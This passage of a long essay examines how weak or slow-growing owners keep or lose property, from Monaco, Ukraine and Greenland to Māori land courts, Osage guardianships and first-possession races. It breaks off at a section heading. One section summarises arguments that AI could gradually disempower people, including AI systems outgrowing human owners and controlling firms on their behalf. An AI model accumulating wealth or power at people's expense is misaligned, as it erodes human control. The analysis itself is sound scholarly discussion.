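Rivalry among larger powers sometimes protects weak states. Monaco's princes accepted Spanish protection in the 1520s and switched to France in 1641. But *State Death* finds that countries between two rivals are the most likely to lose their independence. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, were rivals but divided Poland among themselves. A weak state between rivals is safe only while each rival would rather leave it alone than race to seize it or share it.

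A larger neighbour has little to gain by annexing a microstate. Liechtenstein's 160 square kilometres of mountains and valley would add almost nothing to a large country. Some microstates are also useful to foreigners as places to keep money, and the norm against conquest has made annexing them more embarrassing since 1945.

But a weak state that is useful to foreigners can annoy its neighbours. In 1962 France set up customs checks around Monaco because French people were moving there to avoid tax. The next year Monaco agreed that French citizens who settled there would pay French income tax.

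Monaco kept its independence by making large concessions to France. In 1861 it gave up its claims to Menton and Roquebrune for four million francs. The two towns had made up about 95 per cent of its territory before they broke away in 1848. In 1918 Monaco promised to exercise its sovereignty in line with French interests.

These survivors are also a biased sample. Hundreds of small German states disappeared during the nineteenth century or shortly before it, and most of them were as harmless as Liechtenstein.

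### Kuwait and Ukraine

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it an Iraqi province. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, of which other countries repaid about $54 billion. Iraq later paid $52.4 billion in compensation out of its oil revenue, making the last payment in 2022.

Kuwait's liberation in 1991 is the clearest modern case of outsiders restoring a weak owner's property. The outsiders had a large stake because Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known oil. Iraq was also far weaker than the coalition that expelled it and had no nuclear weapons. A poor country with a stronger invader could not expect the same help.

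Ukraine had written promises to rely on as well as the general norm against conquest. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Fazal thinks the weak Western response to the annexation probably encouraged the invasion.

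After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, but they did not send armies as they had to Kuwait. Fazal, who wants the norm enforced, agrees that protecting Ukraine is probably not worth a third world war. By late 2026 Russia controlled about a fifth of Ukraine, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* WSOC-TV's *Kushner strikes an upbeat tone on Russia-Ukraine talks after rare Senate briefing* reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in early December that peace talks had "not been fruitful to this point".

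Ukraine still holds about four-fifths of its territory, mainly because Ukrainians fought for it with foreign weapons. An owner that neither fought nor had armed allies would probably have lost far more.

### Greenland

Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with fewer than 60,000 people, faced pressure from the United States, the country that had done most to build the norm. President Donald Trump repeatedly demanded the territory. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that he refused for a time to rule out military or economic measures.

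The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in September 2026. Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 in November, according to CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*. The agreement reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also lets the United States set up bases at two new sites and gives it a say over sensitive foreign investments. The agreement has no expiry date, and all sides must agree to any change. If Greenland becomes independent, Denmark and Greenland must ensure that it stays in NATO and takes over the existing defence obligations.

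A 1951 agreement already gave American forces very broad access to Greenland, according to the Indian Express' *Trump says US has 'permanent control' over Greenland security* (2026). Trump therefore exaggerated the change when he said that the new deal gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security. Under the deal's text, in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, further bases still need mutual agreement, and disputes that last 90 days go to deputy ministers and then ministers.

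Greenland kept its land but lost some freedom to decide what a future Greenlandic state may do. This resembles the bargain Christiano described, in which the likely winner of a fight gets concessions without fighting. It is unclear how much the norm of respecting borders helped, since the United States may have held back out of concern for its European allies or because it could get most of what it wanted by agreement.

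### British landed families

Within a country, owners depend on their own government to protect their holdings. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of Britain's land, after a century in which factories, railways and towns had grown much faster than farms. Agriculture's share of national income fell from about a third in 1801 to about 6 per cent in 1901.

Few of these families lost land by force. Many gained from industrial growth because they owned the coal under their fields or the land that cities expanded onto. The Grosvenor family's farmland west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family still owns much of both. Families whose land was useful only for wheat did worse. Cheap American grain arrived in the late 1870s, and English farm rents fell by roughly a quarter over the next two decades.

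Taxes took more. In 1894 Parliament introduced an estate duty on the property a person left at death, with a top rate of 8 per cent. The top rate reached 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. Ignoring growth, an estate taxed at 8 per cent at each of three deaths would keep 78 per cent of its value. At 40 per cent it would keep 22 per cent.

The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later historians have argued that his figure is much too high. Owners sold for several reasons besides tax, including low rents and good prices.

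British landowners' property was safest when they dominated Parliament. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote, and the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets in 1911, after rejecting one that contained new land taxes. Landowners still had fair courts and secure title throughout, but they could no longer decide how much of their wealth the state would take.

### The Amish

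The Amish, a Christian group in North America, closely resemble the patient actor described at the start. Each local church decides which technologies its members may use. Many communities forbid cars and mains electricity but allow members to ride in other people's cars.

The Amish adopt technology slowly, but their population has grown much faster than that of the society around them. It has risen from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000, doubling roughly every twenty years, because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community.

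The Amish refuse to fight and generally avoid going to court, so their safety depends on other people. In 1961 American tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. After a public outcry, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax in 1965. Outsiders also formed a committee to defend Amish parents who would not send their children to school after the eighth grade, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents did not have to.

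The wider society gave up little in either case. The Amish pay other taxes, look after their own old people, buy land at the market price and hold nothing that their neighbours cannot buy elsewhere. Nobody has taken their farms in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, but farmland there has become so expensive that many Amish men now work in carpentry or other trades.

### Titles that courts and governments revived

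Some Indigenous peoples recovered part of what they had lost, or won recognition of rights that governments had ignored. Alaska's Native peoples had claims to most of the state but no treaty settling them. In 1966 the federal government stopped most transfers of public land in Alaska until the claims were resolved. Two years later, companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay and wanted to build a pipeline across the state.

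In the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (1971), Congress gave Native-owned corporations about 44 million acres, or 12 per cent of Alaska, and nearly $1 billion. In return, it ended Native claims to the rest. Oil companies had wanted the claims settled quickly, which gave the claimants bargaining power that most tribes had lacked a century earlier. Shareholders could not sell their shares in the corporations to outsiders for the first twenty years, and Congress later extended this protection.

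In *Mabo v. Queensland (No. 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia ruled that British settlement had not automatically ended Indigenous rights to land. Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders had brought the case in 1982. A government grant of full ownership still ended native title on the same land, so the ruling did not threaten suburban homeowners, and the surviving claims are mostly in remote areas that settlers had wanted least.

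In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation a treaty had promised to the Creek Nation, so Oklahoma could not prosecute Native Americans for serious crimes there. Lower courts soon applied the ruling to other tribes' reservations, including the Cherokees', extending it to most of eastern Oklahoma. No house or farm changed owners, because the case was about who could prosecute crimes.

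Two years later, after one judge was replaced, the Court partly weakened the promise it had revived in *McGirt* after more than a century. It ruled in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, again by five votes to four, that states could prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

### Russia's frozen reserves

An owner that keeps its wealth abroad depends on the government of the country where it is held. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's central bank held a large part of its reserves in Europe, mostly through Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for investors. The European Union froze those reserves. Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian state assets in September 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*, though other reports give about €185 billion.

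At first the EU's freeze on Russia's assets would lapse unless all member states renewed it every six months. In December 2025 *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) replaced this arrangement with a ban on transferring the assets to Russia. The Council calls the ban temporary and intends to end it when Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine enough for reconstruction and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) describes the assets as frozen "temporarily – but possibly indefinitely".

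According to the regulation, Russia's central bank still owns its assets, which are a claim on the European institutions holding them. The cash that builds up as its bonds mature does not belong to it. Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă* reports that Euroclear has passed nearly €8 billion of interest to the European Commission to support Ukraine. If prices rose 2 per cent a year, a claim that earned nothing for ten years would lose about 18 per cent of its purchasing power, even if the owner got every euro back.

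EU leaders have so far not taken the principal. A plan to use it for Ukraine failed in December 2025, largely because Belgium feared the legal and financial risks. In November 2026 a Euroclear manager told the European Parliament that investors were again questioning Europe's commitment to protecting assets. Euroclear would bear much of the risk, so it has reason to stress the danger. But it also holds €46 trillion for its clients, and their worry is the one Assadi's argument relies on, that their own assets could be taken next.

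Russia can retaliate too. It has seized European companies' property, and a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). A patient owner that had attacked nobody would be less likely to have its savings frozen, but if they were frozen, it would probably have no such way to retaliate.

### Which protections need a balance of power?

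Most of the reasons these owners kept their holdings apply only when no single party is much stronger than everyone else.

| What protected the owner | Main examples | Does it need a rough balance among the strong? |
|---|---|---|
| The holding was worth little to others | Liechtenstein, remote native title in Australia | No |
| Stronger parties wanted the owner's agreement | Alaska, Greenland | Partly, because a party that nobody can restrain need not ask |
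| Outsiders could punish a seizure | Kuwait, to some extent Ukraine | Yes |
| A seizure would alarm other owners | The Russian reserves | Yes, because those owners must be able to resist or move their money |
| Courts could overrule a government | The Amish, *Mabo*, *McGirt* | Yes, but the balance can be inside one state |

Courts have no armies, so they need someone stronger to enforce their rulings, or a government that would lose support by ignoring them. Oklahoma obeyed *McGirt* partly because the federal government backed the Court. Georgia had ignored *Worcester* when the president would not enforce it.

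Owners whose land is worth little may keep it even beside a neighbour that nobody can restrain. That protection can end quickly, as it did in the Black Hills once the Army reported gold. Robots that could turn ordinary rock and sunlight into more robots would make almost any land worth taking.

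## Can owners be displaced without any breach of the law?

A stronger party can acquire a weaker owner's land without seizing it or threatening to, through bad bargains, debts and changes in the law. A reliable legal order makes such transfers quicker and more certain.

### Bargains, debts, taxes and compulsory purchase

Courts will cancel a sale for fraud or threats, but rarely because one side understood the deal better. Suppose an owner trades with a better-informed partner and loses 2 per cent of its remaining wealth on each deal. After 100 deals it has about 13 per cent of its original wealth left, although no single deal was bad enough to take to court.

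Debt is more dangerous for an owner whose wealth grows slowly when others grow fast, because their demand for loans raises interest rates. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and gains 2 per cent a year, and its owner borrows 10 at 10 per cent interest. If the owner repays nothing, the debt exceeds the value of the farm after 31 years. The lender can usually force a sale long before that.

A property tax can push out an owner who has no debts. Suppose a village's land is worth 100 and brings in 4 a year, and the tax is 1 per cent of the market price. The village pays 1 and keeps 3. If richer neighbours bid the price of land up 60-fold, the tax rises to 60, and the village has to sell land to pay it. California has limited this danger since 1978 by letting a property's taxable value rise by no more than 2 per cent a year until its owner sells.

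Governments can also force owners to sell their land. The US Constitution requires a public use and just compensation, which normally means the market price. A community that values its valley at 300 still loses 200 if the government pays the full market price of 100. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a Connecticut city could take people's homes for a private redevelopment, because the project was meant to bring jobs and tax revenue. In future, a city could justify taking homes for a data centre on the same grounds.

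### The Dawes Act

The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, let the American government divide reservations that tribes owned in common. Each head of household typically received 160 acres. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the family could use it but not sell it. The family then became its full owner.

FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* reports that Indian land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres, which would leave about 52 million. On either count, Indians lost more than 60 per cent of the land they still held in 1887. *Dawes General Allotment Act* reports that the government divided only 118 of 213 reservations.

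Tribes lost much of the land as "surplus". If a reservation had a million acres and 2,000 families each received 160, the families would get 320,000 acres in total, and the government would buy the other 680,000 and sell them to settlers. Some treaties required the tribe's consent to any such sale, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override those treaties, so a sale without consent was legal under American law even though it broke a promise to the tribe.

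Owners lost more land once the trusts ended, because they could then sell their plots and had to pay tax on them. Many had little money to farm with. *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* notes that the government often spent no more than $10 a year per person on farming equipment. Officials also forced owners to lease out land that officials judged was not in productive use. Under that rule, a patient community that wanted to leave its land alone would have lost the use of it.

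According to Perlego's *Dawes Act*, many supporters of the policy wanted to protect Indians from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the loss. The first group hoped individual ownership would be safer than tribal ownership, but in practice it let buyers deal with one family at a time.

### New Zealand's Native Land Court

New Zealand's settler government set up the Native Land Court in 1865 to turn customary Māori ownership into titles that settlers could buy. Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, reports in *Native Land Court, 1865* that the court had issued titles to 5,013,839 acres by June 1872. Māori did not have to bring their land to the court, but nearly all the land they still owned eventually went through it.

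Māori owners could not safely stay away from the court, because one claimant could start a case over land that many people shared. The historian Vincent O'Malley explains in NZ Herald's *The legislation behind a 'shocking story' of Māori land loss* that people who boycotted the court lost their land. Those who attended might wait for weeks or months in a distant town, and had to pay for a survey if they won. Te Ara's *Native Lands Acts 1862 and 1865* quotes an 1883 newspaper complaint that, unless land was quite valuable, securing it cost more than it was worth. Many successful claimants had to sell land to cover the cost of proving ownership.

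Māori owners with title to their land could farm or lease it instead of selling it. But the historian Aroha Harris says in Te Ao Māori News' *Māori Land Court turns 159* (2024) that banks would not lend to Māori farmers, so selling the land was easier than keeping and developing it.

In its early years, New Zealand's Native Land Court often listed no more than ten owners on a title, even if hundreds of people had rights in the land. Communities may have meant the ten to act as trustees, but in law they became the only owners and could sell without asking anyone else. Te Ara's *The Native Land Court in practice* describes how chiefs in Hawke's Bay exchanged their interests for fencing wire, brandy and suits, and how some fell into debt.

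After protests and an official inquiry, Parliament abolished the ten-owner rule in 1873. The new law listed every owner and, unless a will said otherwise, divided each share equally among the owner's children, as Te Ara's *Native Lands Act 1865* explains. With four children in each generation, an owner's great-grandchildren would each hold a sixty-fourth of the original share. Shares this small were hard to farm, and buyers could easily acquire them one by one.

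Māori had good reason to call the court *te kōti tango whenua*, the land-taking court, but it was only one cause of their land loss. The Crown acquired more land than private buyers did, some of it through the confiscations of the 1860s.

### The Osage guardianships

The Osage of Oklahoma started from a much stronger position. When Congress divided their land in 1906, the tribe kept the minerals beneath it in common. Each person on the tribal roll received a *headright*, an inheritable share of the mineral income. Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* reports that by 1923 the reservation had 8,579 oil wells, which brought in $27 million a year. Each of the 2,229 headrights therefore paid about $12,000 a year, when most American workers earned less than $2,000.

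The government treated many Osages as "incompetent" to manage this money, and county courts appointed local white lawyers and businessmen as their guardians. Marketplace's *How government-mandated "guardianship" enabled the Osage murders* (2023) reports that a guardian could refuse a purchase as small as a tube of toothpaste. A 1921 Act of Congress declared all Osages American citizens but capped payments at $1,000 a quarter for adults without a certificate of competency. If such an adult had a guardian, the guardian received the money.

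The writer and activist Zitkala-Sa, who attended a guardianship hearing in Osage County in November 1923, describes the case of Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. Roberts was supposed to receive $75 a week, but her guardian told her that she had no money and sometimes lent her $1.50 or $2.50 of his own. He limited her shopping to his own store, which charged her full price for worn blankets. He also charged her estate $2,750 for eight months of petrol, which his father-in-law sold. At about 22 cents a gallon and ten miles to the gallon, that would have been enough to drive about 125,000 miles.

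The judge who had approved the bill had become the guardian's lawyer by the time of the hearing, and the new judge dismissed Roberts's case within half an hour. Zitkala-Sa, who was campaigning for Indian rights and called the system "legalized robbery", got many of these details from Roberts herself but saw the hearing in person.

The total that guardians took is hard to estimate. In November 1924 the Supreme Court ruled in *Work v. United States ex Rel. Lynn* that the $1,000 limit also applied to payments to guardians, and the Secretary of the Interior had to invest the rest for the owner. Schilling's report for History.com that guardians kept everything above the $1,000 allowance in 1925, when headrights paid an average of $3,350 a quarter, is therefore too sweeping. But guardians had certainly received larger sums before the ruling, because U.S. Congress (1925) passed a law the following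 February ordering them to return anything above $4,000 a year for each adult.

Some people committed outright crimes to get Osage money, including at least two dozen murders and possibly hundreds. But the guardianships could work without such crimes. Prosecutors charged only about two dozen guardians with corruption, and all settled out of court.

The 1925 law also barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting the victim's estate, and it gave the Secretary of the Interior a veto over new guardians. Both reforms came from Congress rather than the county courts, which had appointed the guardians and were where Osages had to bring their complaints.

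Unlike most Indigenous owners, the Osage held a share in a booming industry, which should have protected them from falling behind. They kept the minerals but lost much of the benefit because other people decided how to spend the income.

### When states and markets stop needing people

The Osages' neighbours gained little by treating them fairly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could put almost everyone in a position similar to the Osages', even if no AI system escaped human control.

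Businesses now serve ordinary people because they have wages to spend. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments responsive.

AI would weaken the dependence through a series of lawful decisions. A firm replaces its accountants with software because it is cheaper, and a ministry automates its tax office for the same reason. Companies that profit from the change then have more money to lobby for laws that favour further automation. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less to lose by neglecting its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

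People could stay rich in absolute terms for a while and lose only influence. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until food and housing became unaffordable. Laws might also become too complicated for anyone to understand without an AI system's help.

Money might also become more powerful. A rich employer today cannot be sure of hiring the world's best engineer, who may not want the job. If an AI system had the same skill, anyone with enough money could run a copy. A patient community could therefore buy expertise that it could never attract now. But its members could no longer gain influence by threatening to strike, and people born without savings would have few ways to acquire any.

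Other things besides dependence on citizens keep governments responsive. Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil, though it was already a stable one. Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries pay large sums to people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. But old people can vote, and younger taxpayers expect to be old one day. It is less clear what would replace these reasons if AI systems paid most of the taxes.

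The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stopped while people still did much of the necessary work, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Machines that own property

In *Dos Capital*, a blog post replying to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own any, even if everyone respected human property. AI systems would be the best investors, and those that invested for themselves would outgrow human owners.

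Suppose AI systems start with a thousandth of all wealth and grow it at 20 per cent a year, while people's wealth grows at 5 per cent. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 52 years and 99 per cent after about 86, even though people would by then have 66 times as much as they started with.

People could narrow the gap by owning part of what grows, as in the earlier examples, but Mowshowitz doubts that they would keep making sound decisions if AI systems understood far more than they did.

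A ban on machine ownership would remove the most direct route to displacing owners. Kulveit and colleagues list it among possible safeguards but expect strong incentives to get around such rules. For example, a company with human shareholders could leave every decision to an AI system and reinvest all its profits on the system's advice. The shareholders would own the company on paper without controlling it or receiving much from it.

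### Taxing the fast and the patient

Taxes could return some of the gains to people who fall behind. Trammell and Ho compare how much control over capital citizens would get under several ways of distributing the money. A basic income gives them cash. A state investment fund lets their government vote as a shareholder. "Universal basic capital" gives citizens shares of their own, so they would still receive dividends if a company moved abroad. The option with the most control would also give citizens devices that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can stop production by striking.

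Trammell and Ho deliberately leave aside how the state would raise the money, but the method matters a great deal to a patient owner. In the earlier example, the slow owner had 269 units after 50 years and the fast one had 11,739. If the government taxed both holdings at 1 per cent and split the revenue equally, the slow owner would pay about 3 units and receive about 60.

The same tax has a very different effect if the government spends the money on something else. A yearly tax of 2 per cent would take all the growth of an owner whose wealth rises by 2 per cent a year, but only about a fifth of the growth of one whose wealth rises by 10 per cent. Their relative shares would change just as they would without the tax. Exempting modest holdings would let small owners keep their growth.

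A government may also find it easier to tax patient owners, such as villagers who cannot move their fields, than an AI company that can threaten to move its computers to another country. Competition for mobile businesses could push governments to tax land instead.

Mowshowitz describes a wealth tax as a mild form of not respecting property. He thinks a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort if AI made the world rich enough and governments could collect it. A constitution that banned all such taxes would protect the village's fields, but it would also protect the fortunes used to bid up the price of land, and people without savings would depend on charity.

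Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on payments from the state, the government gains economic power over them just as it comes to need them less. Giving citizens shares would reduce this danger, because a dividend does not need a new vote in parliament each year, but the government could still take the shares back.

### What could protect a weaker owner?

An AI adviser could help owners with bargains and debts by reading every contract, comparing prices and warning them when a loan would probably lead to losing the farm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI "delegates" that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. An adviser does not have to be as clever as the other side if it can refuse any offer it does not understand. The owner would miss some good deals but avoid many bad ones.

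Refusing to sell does not protect owners from a tax, a compulsory purchase or a court that rules in their absence. The Osage guardians also showed that an adviser who controls the money can do more harm than an outside buyer. Owners would need to be able to dismiss their AI advisers, and might need several from different developers to check one another. A court might still find people incompetent to manage complicated investments, since almost anyone might look incompetent beside a superhuman investor.

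Limits on sales protect owners from their own mistakes and from pressure to sell. Universal basic capital might include such limits. The 1925 Osage law made many debts invalid unless the Secretary of the Interior approved them. But an owner who cannot sell or mortgage land will find it harder to borrow for a tractor or a hospital bill. Somebody also has to decide when to allow exceptions. The Osages had to accept the government's choice of that person, but a community that set up its own trust could choose for itself.

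Constitutional protection makes unfavourable laws harder to pass. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. But judges can change what a clause means without an amendment. The homeowners in *Kelo* relied on the same constitutional text as earlier owners, and they lost by one vote.

Owners with political power can oppose a bad law before it passes or repeal it afterwards. In 1867 New Zealand gave Māori four seats in a parliament of more than 70, when their population would have justified about 15. Four members could speak against land laws but could not block them, and even 15 would have needed allies among the settlers to do so.

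More than 40 states tightened their rules on compulsory purchase after *Kelo*, largely because millions of other Americans could imagine losing their houses as the Connecticut homeowners had. A community that held land in common and left most of it unused would have fewer neighbours who feared the same loss.

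## Who gets the resources that nobody owns yet?

A community that leaves its land idle still has a title to defend, but it has no title to resources that nobody owns yet. Under the usual rule, those go to whoever takes them first.

### The fox and the faster hunter

Economists and lawyers call this rule *first possession*. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004) describes it as the dominant way of establishing property rights in custom and law. It is easy to apply, because nobody has to hold an auction or decide who deserves the resource, and neighbours can usually see who has it.

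American law students often learn the rule from *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 dispute before the New York Supreme Court of Judicature. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post's lawyer argued that "hot pursuit" was enough to make the fox Post's, while Pierson's lawyer argued that ownership required physical possession. The court sided with Pierson. The majority would also have accepted trapping or mortally wounding the fox as grounds for ownership, but not merely chasing it. It thought a clear rule would prevent quarrels. One judge dissented and would have given the fox to a hunter with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

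Both rules reward speed, since the majority's favours the hunter who kills first and the dissenter's favours the one who starts chasing first. A rule for asteroids could likewise favour the first astronomer to spot one, the first probe to land on it or the first company to mine it. A patient actor might prefer the earliest stage, since a telescope costs much less than a mine. But then somebody with a good telescope could claim thousands of asteroids without visiting any of them.

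### How a race uses up the prize

When several people want the same unowned thing, they may spend much of its value trying to claim it first. The economist Gordon Tullock gave a simple model of such contests in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Each rival decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

Suppose the prize is worth V. A rival that spends x while the others together spend y can expect to gain

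V × x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending is worthwhile as long as it raises the expected prize by more than one unit, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² is greater than 1. If n rivals are equally capable, each stops after spending V × (n − 1)/n², and together they spend V × (n − 1)/n.

If a prize is worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each and use up half its value. Ten rivals spend 9 each and use up 90 per cent. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its expected gain is only 1. An eleventh actor would give up an expected gain of less than 1 by staying out.

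A patient actor loses far more by staying out if few rivals compete or if it could have been one of the faster ones. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and one gets four times as much effort as the other from each unit it spends. Each spends 16, but the faster one wins 80 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is 64, against 4 for the slower one. The race wastes only 32 per cent of the prize, and almost everything left goes to the faster rival.

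Lueck and Miceli describe a similar pattern in resources that anyone may use, such as an open fishery. If there are enough users and all are alike, competition destroys the resource's whole value. Users with lower costs than the others still make a profit, which gives them a reason to oppose any new system of property rights. The fastest actor may therefore have the least reason to want unowned resources divided before competition for them starts.

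Waste can also continue after the race. Someone who claims a whole pasture has reason to look after it. But hunters on the American plains could not control a living herd of bison, so each owned only the animals he killed. *Property Law* calls this the *rule of capture*, under which people own what they take out of a resource but not the resource itself. A hunter had little reason to spare a bison, because the next hunter could kill it.

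### Free land in the American West

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers up to 160 acres of federal land, typically for a small fee. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) reports that the first person to register a plot could claim it, but had to live on it for five years, farm it and build a home before receiving full title. By 1934 the government had transferred 270 million acres this way, roughly a seventh of the contiguous United States.

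Free land encouraged people to settle too early. Suppose a plot will be worth $600 once a railway arrives, and a settler loses $100 for each year he lives there before then. A settler who comes one year early still gains $500. Another can beat him by coming two years early, and a third by coming three. If enough people are equally able to farm the plot, someone will come nearly six years early and keep almost none of its value.

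*Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (Allen 2019) argues that this waste helped the federal government secure the West. In 1862 the government had a weak hold on the region, where the Confederacy, foreign powers and Indian nations all threatened its claims. In Allen's account, free land drew in settlers and railway builders whose presence made federal ownership real, so that the government could later sell other land. For example, if holding a district with soldiers would have cost 50 and the rush wasted 30 of the district's value, the rush was cheaper. A conference abstract for the same project, *Giving Away an Empire*, calls this approach a "second-best strategy".

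It was cheap only for the government. Much of the land had belonged to Indian nations, and this comparison leaves out their loss. Homesteading also continued after the West was militarily secure. *Late Homesteading* counts about 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states and finds that 63 per cent of them date from after 1895. Allen and Leonard argue that this happened because the government had taken a great deal of tribal land on doubtful legal grounds and feared losing it in court. Once settlers had built farms and towns there, a court that ruled for a tribe would probably award it money instead of land, as the Supreme Court later did in the case of the Black Hills. Late homesteads were most common where the government was most open to a legal challenge, which fits this explanation.

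If an actor waits to contest a rival's claim until the rival has built on the land, a court may be willing to award compensation but not to remove everyone who lives there.

In Oklahoma, people literally raced for land. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (Allen and Leonard, 2020) describes how a gunshot at noon on 22 April 1889 opened the first of six land giveaways. Their earlier study of more than 73,000 claims, *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (2019), found that people moved faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper, so spending on speed used up some of the land's value. They also found that popular accounts greatly exaggerate how many people rushed, and in Tullock's model fewer rivals would have meant less waste.

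For one of the Oklahoma openings, in 1901, the government held a lottery instead of a race. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho 1998) compares the two methods. A fast horse did not improve anyone's chances in the lottery, so a patient actor could enter on equal terms. The winners still had to settle the land to keep it.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The Oklahoma land rushes ended when the land ran out. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race from star to star that lasts long enough to change what kind of people, or machines, are at the front.

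In his model, colonists send out small ships called seeds. A seed that reaches an unoccupied "oasis", such as a star, founds a colony, which gathers resources and launches seeds of its own. The first to land owns the oasis. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R/(C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered by launch, minus the fixed amount it uses however many seeds it sends. C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Launching sooner lowers R, and flying faster may raise C or A.

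Suppose R is 10,000, each seed takes 10 units of resources to make, and one seed in 100 survives. Each colony then delivers ten surviving seeds. Another line of colonists could launch sooner or fly faster, deliver only five, and still grow in number while pulling ahead. A third could overtake that line by delivering only two. The front stops speeding up only when G, the average number of seeds from each oasis that start a new colony, falls to 1 and the colonists at the front are putting everything else into speed.

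If colonies differ in what they value and pass their values on, those that stop to build cities or to think fall behind. After enough generations, the front of the expansion consists of descendants of colonists who didn't stop, even if none of them values speed for its own sake. Carlsmith's "locust-like" actor, which would burn a galaxy to travel slightly faster, is an extreme version of these colonists.

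The race does not use up everything. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry might leave most of a star's light unused because collecting it would take too long to be worthwhile. He proposed this partly to explain how colonists could have passed our part of the galaxy without leaving an obvious trace.

A patient actor might therefore find plenty to use behind the front. But Hanson did not model slower followers in detail, and he ignored differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis. He did estimate that a second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the volume of the first if it travelled at less than about 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

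The model also separates leaving first from arriving first. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light-year, colonists at the front do better to stay at an oasis until growth there begins to slow, since the extra resources buy more seeds or better ones. A simple calculation shows why a short delay need not be fatal:

- A probe travelling at 50 per cent of the speed of light reaches a star 100 light-years away after 200 years.
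- A probe that leaves ten years later at 53 per cent arrives after about 199 years, counted from the first launch, and wins.
- A probe that leaves with the first one but travels 1 per cent slower arrives two years late and gets nothing.

Waiting helps only if the patient actor ends up with better probes than its rivals. An expansionist that kept improving its probes would also launch faster ones.

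Hanson's bleakest results depend heavily on his assumptions that nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases and that colonies are free to act on different values. He thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. In a later chapter, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that how descendants behave depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A government that controlled the design of every seed could prevent selection for speed.

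Selection for faster colonists also needs many generations. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) argued that a single solar system might have enough material and energy to send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. If so, colonists would need far fewer stops, and the first launchers' values might survive the journey. That would prevent the outcome Hanson describes, in which selection favors colonists who use up resources to spread faster, but a fast first launcher could still take most of the frontier.

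### Owning the ore but not the Moon

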